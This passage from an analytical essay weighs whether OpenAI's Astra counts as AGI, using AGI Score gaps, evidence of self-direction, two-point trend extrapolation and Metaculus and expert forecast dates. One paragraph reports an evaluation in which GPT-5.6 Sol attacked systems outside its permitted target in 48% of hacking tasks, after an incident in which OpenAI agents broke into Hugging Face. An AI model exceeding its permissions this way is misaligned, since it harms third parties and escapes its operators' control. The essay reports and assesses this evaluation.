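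An assessor can't honestly give a total with this many scores missing. To fill the gaps with GPT-5's scores, the assessor would have to assume that nothing had improved in those areas, and to fill them with full marks, that the system already has the abilities the test is meant to check.

The evidence allows a provisional check of one forecast. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* called a score of 100% unlikely within the next year. That year is almost over, and nothing in these results contradicts the forecast. Astra would probably lose points on retrieval, and nobody has shown that it can store new memories without notes. But the forecast was easy to get right, because GPT-5 had scored far below 100%.

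### Does Astra direct itself?

Even a complete AGI Score wouldn't resolve the newsletter reader's objection, so self-direction needs separate evidence. Business Standard reports that Astra can fill out forms, build websites and install software largely on its own once someone gives it a goal. This is evidence that Astra needs little supervision during a task, but not that it can choose its own tasks.

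OpenAI also claims that if a user doesn't answer a question, Astra continues with sensible assumptions but waits before making consequential decisions. It says that when a user adds an instruction partway through a task, Astra takes it into account and continues the original task, which earlier models sometimes dropped. Both behaviours would be signs of persistence and good judgement about when to stop, but OpenAI supports the claims with selected examples and gives no success rates. Astra's first place on Vending-Bench 2 is better evidence of persistence.

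ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing self-direction than anything in the AGI Score, because the system has to discover each game's goal for itself. But a designer chose that goal, and the harness prompts the system for every move. A system could win every game and still be unable to decide what is worth doing when nobody has given it a goal, such as when working in a shop on a quiet morning.

OpenAI also gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked anything outside the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A model can pass a test based on one incident and still exceed its permissions in a situation its developers didn't anticipate.

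An assessor could reasonably say that Astra shows some persistence. But none of this shows what Astra would do with an open-ended brief and a daily message containing only the time. It is still unknown whether Astra can choose its own work or run indefinitely without engineers.

### Drawing a line through two scores

Many people will want to use the AGI Score to predict when AGI will arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, released about 2.4 years earlier in March 2023. That is a gain of about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, a system would gain the remaining 43 points in another 3.4 years and reach 100% around January 2029.

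This is weak evidence for any date. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so the fit can't show whether progress is linear. The date is also sensitive to grading. If the correct scores were 32% for GPT-4 and 52% for GPT-5, the same calculation would give the middle of 2031. If they were 22% and 62%, it would give late 2027. Two careful graders could differ by that much, since five points is only half the weight of one ability.

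The total also combines abilities that improved at very different rates. On-the-spot reasoning rose from nothing to 70%, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. If we extend a separate line for each ability and stop it at full marks, reasoning would reach full marks by about August 2026, vision in early 2029 and working memory in late 2032. The three abilities that didn't improve would stay where they are, so the total would never rise above 77%.

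That second forecast is no better than the first, because an ability that has been stuck for years can improve suddenly. A new method of storing memories could add ten points in one release. But the same two profiles can be used to predict AGI in early 2029 or no AGI at all, depending on whether one extends the trend in the total score or in each of its parts. Anyone who quotes the first date should explain why memory would make similar gains once reasoning and mathematics reach full marks.

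A third score would help test the simple line, which predicts about 70% for a model released in September 2026. A very different total for Astra from independent graders would be a good reason to abandon the line. A total close to 70% would give it some support, though the last points may be harder to earn than the earlier ones.

### Forecasts that use other definitions

Most published forecasts of AGI don't use the AGI Score. Two of the best known come from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions have written rules. In July 2026, before Astra's release, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

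The first question requires a single system to do four things:

1. Pass for a person in a typed conversation, by the standard of a former chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize
2. Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
3. Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
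4. Explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Someone has to set up each of these tests and start the system, so a passive AI could pass them all. The tests also cover much less than the ten abilities. A date for this question is therefore weak evidence of when a system will reach an AGI Score of 100%. The date may depend partly on when someone runs these particular tests on one system.

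The second question has harder requirements. The system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation, conducted in text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it. It has to answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems, from two sets of tests that Dan Hendrycks helped create. It also has to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions.

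The last requirement is the only one that calls for autonomous action, and even there a person supplies the instructions. It also requires motor skill, so part of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates may reflect how long people expect robotics to take. A system could have an AGI Score of 100% and still not meet this question's requirements because it couldn't put a small plastic wheel on an axle.

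*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel on when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

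Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who accepted that estimate, and who thought that AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2050 if it arrived by 2100, would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. A headline that experts expect AGI in 2050 would omit the condition.

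| Forecast | Median date | What the system must beat or pass | Must it work unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Four fairly narrow tests | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics tests | Only while building the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not stated, but many of the jobs require it |

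One person could hold all three of these views without contradiction, so the gap of more than 20 years between the first date and the last doesn't measure how much people disagree about how fast AI will progress. The institute's definition requires far more than Metaculus's does. It also requires more than the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, since a well-educated adult is rarely among the best 10% in even one profession, let alone all of them.

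The institute's standard also demands the most self-direction, although it doesn't use the term. Managers, scientists and company founders do mainly non-physical work, and much of it consists of deciding what to do next and what to give up. An AI that waited for instructions could outperform most of them on individual tasks, but it could hardly do the whole job better. An AI could meet the standard without paying for its own servers, since no company expects that of its managers.
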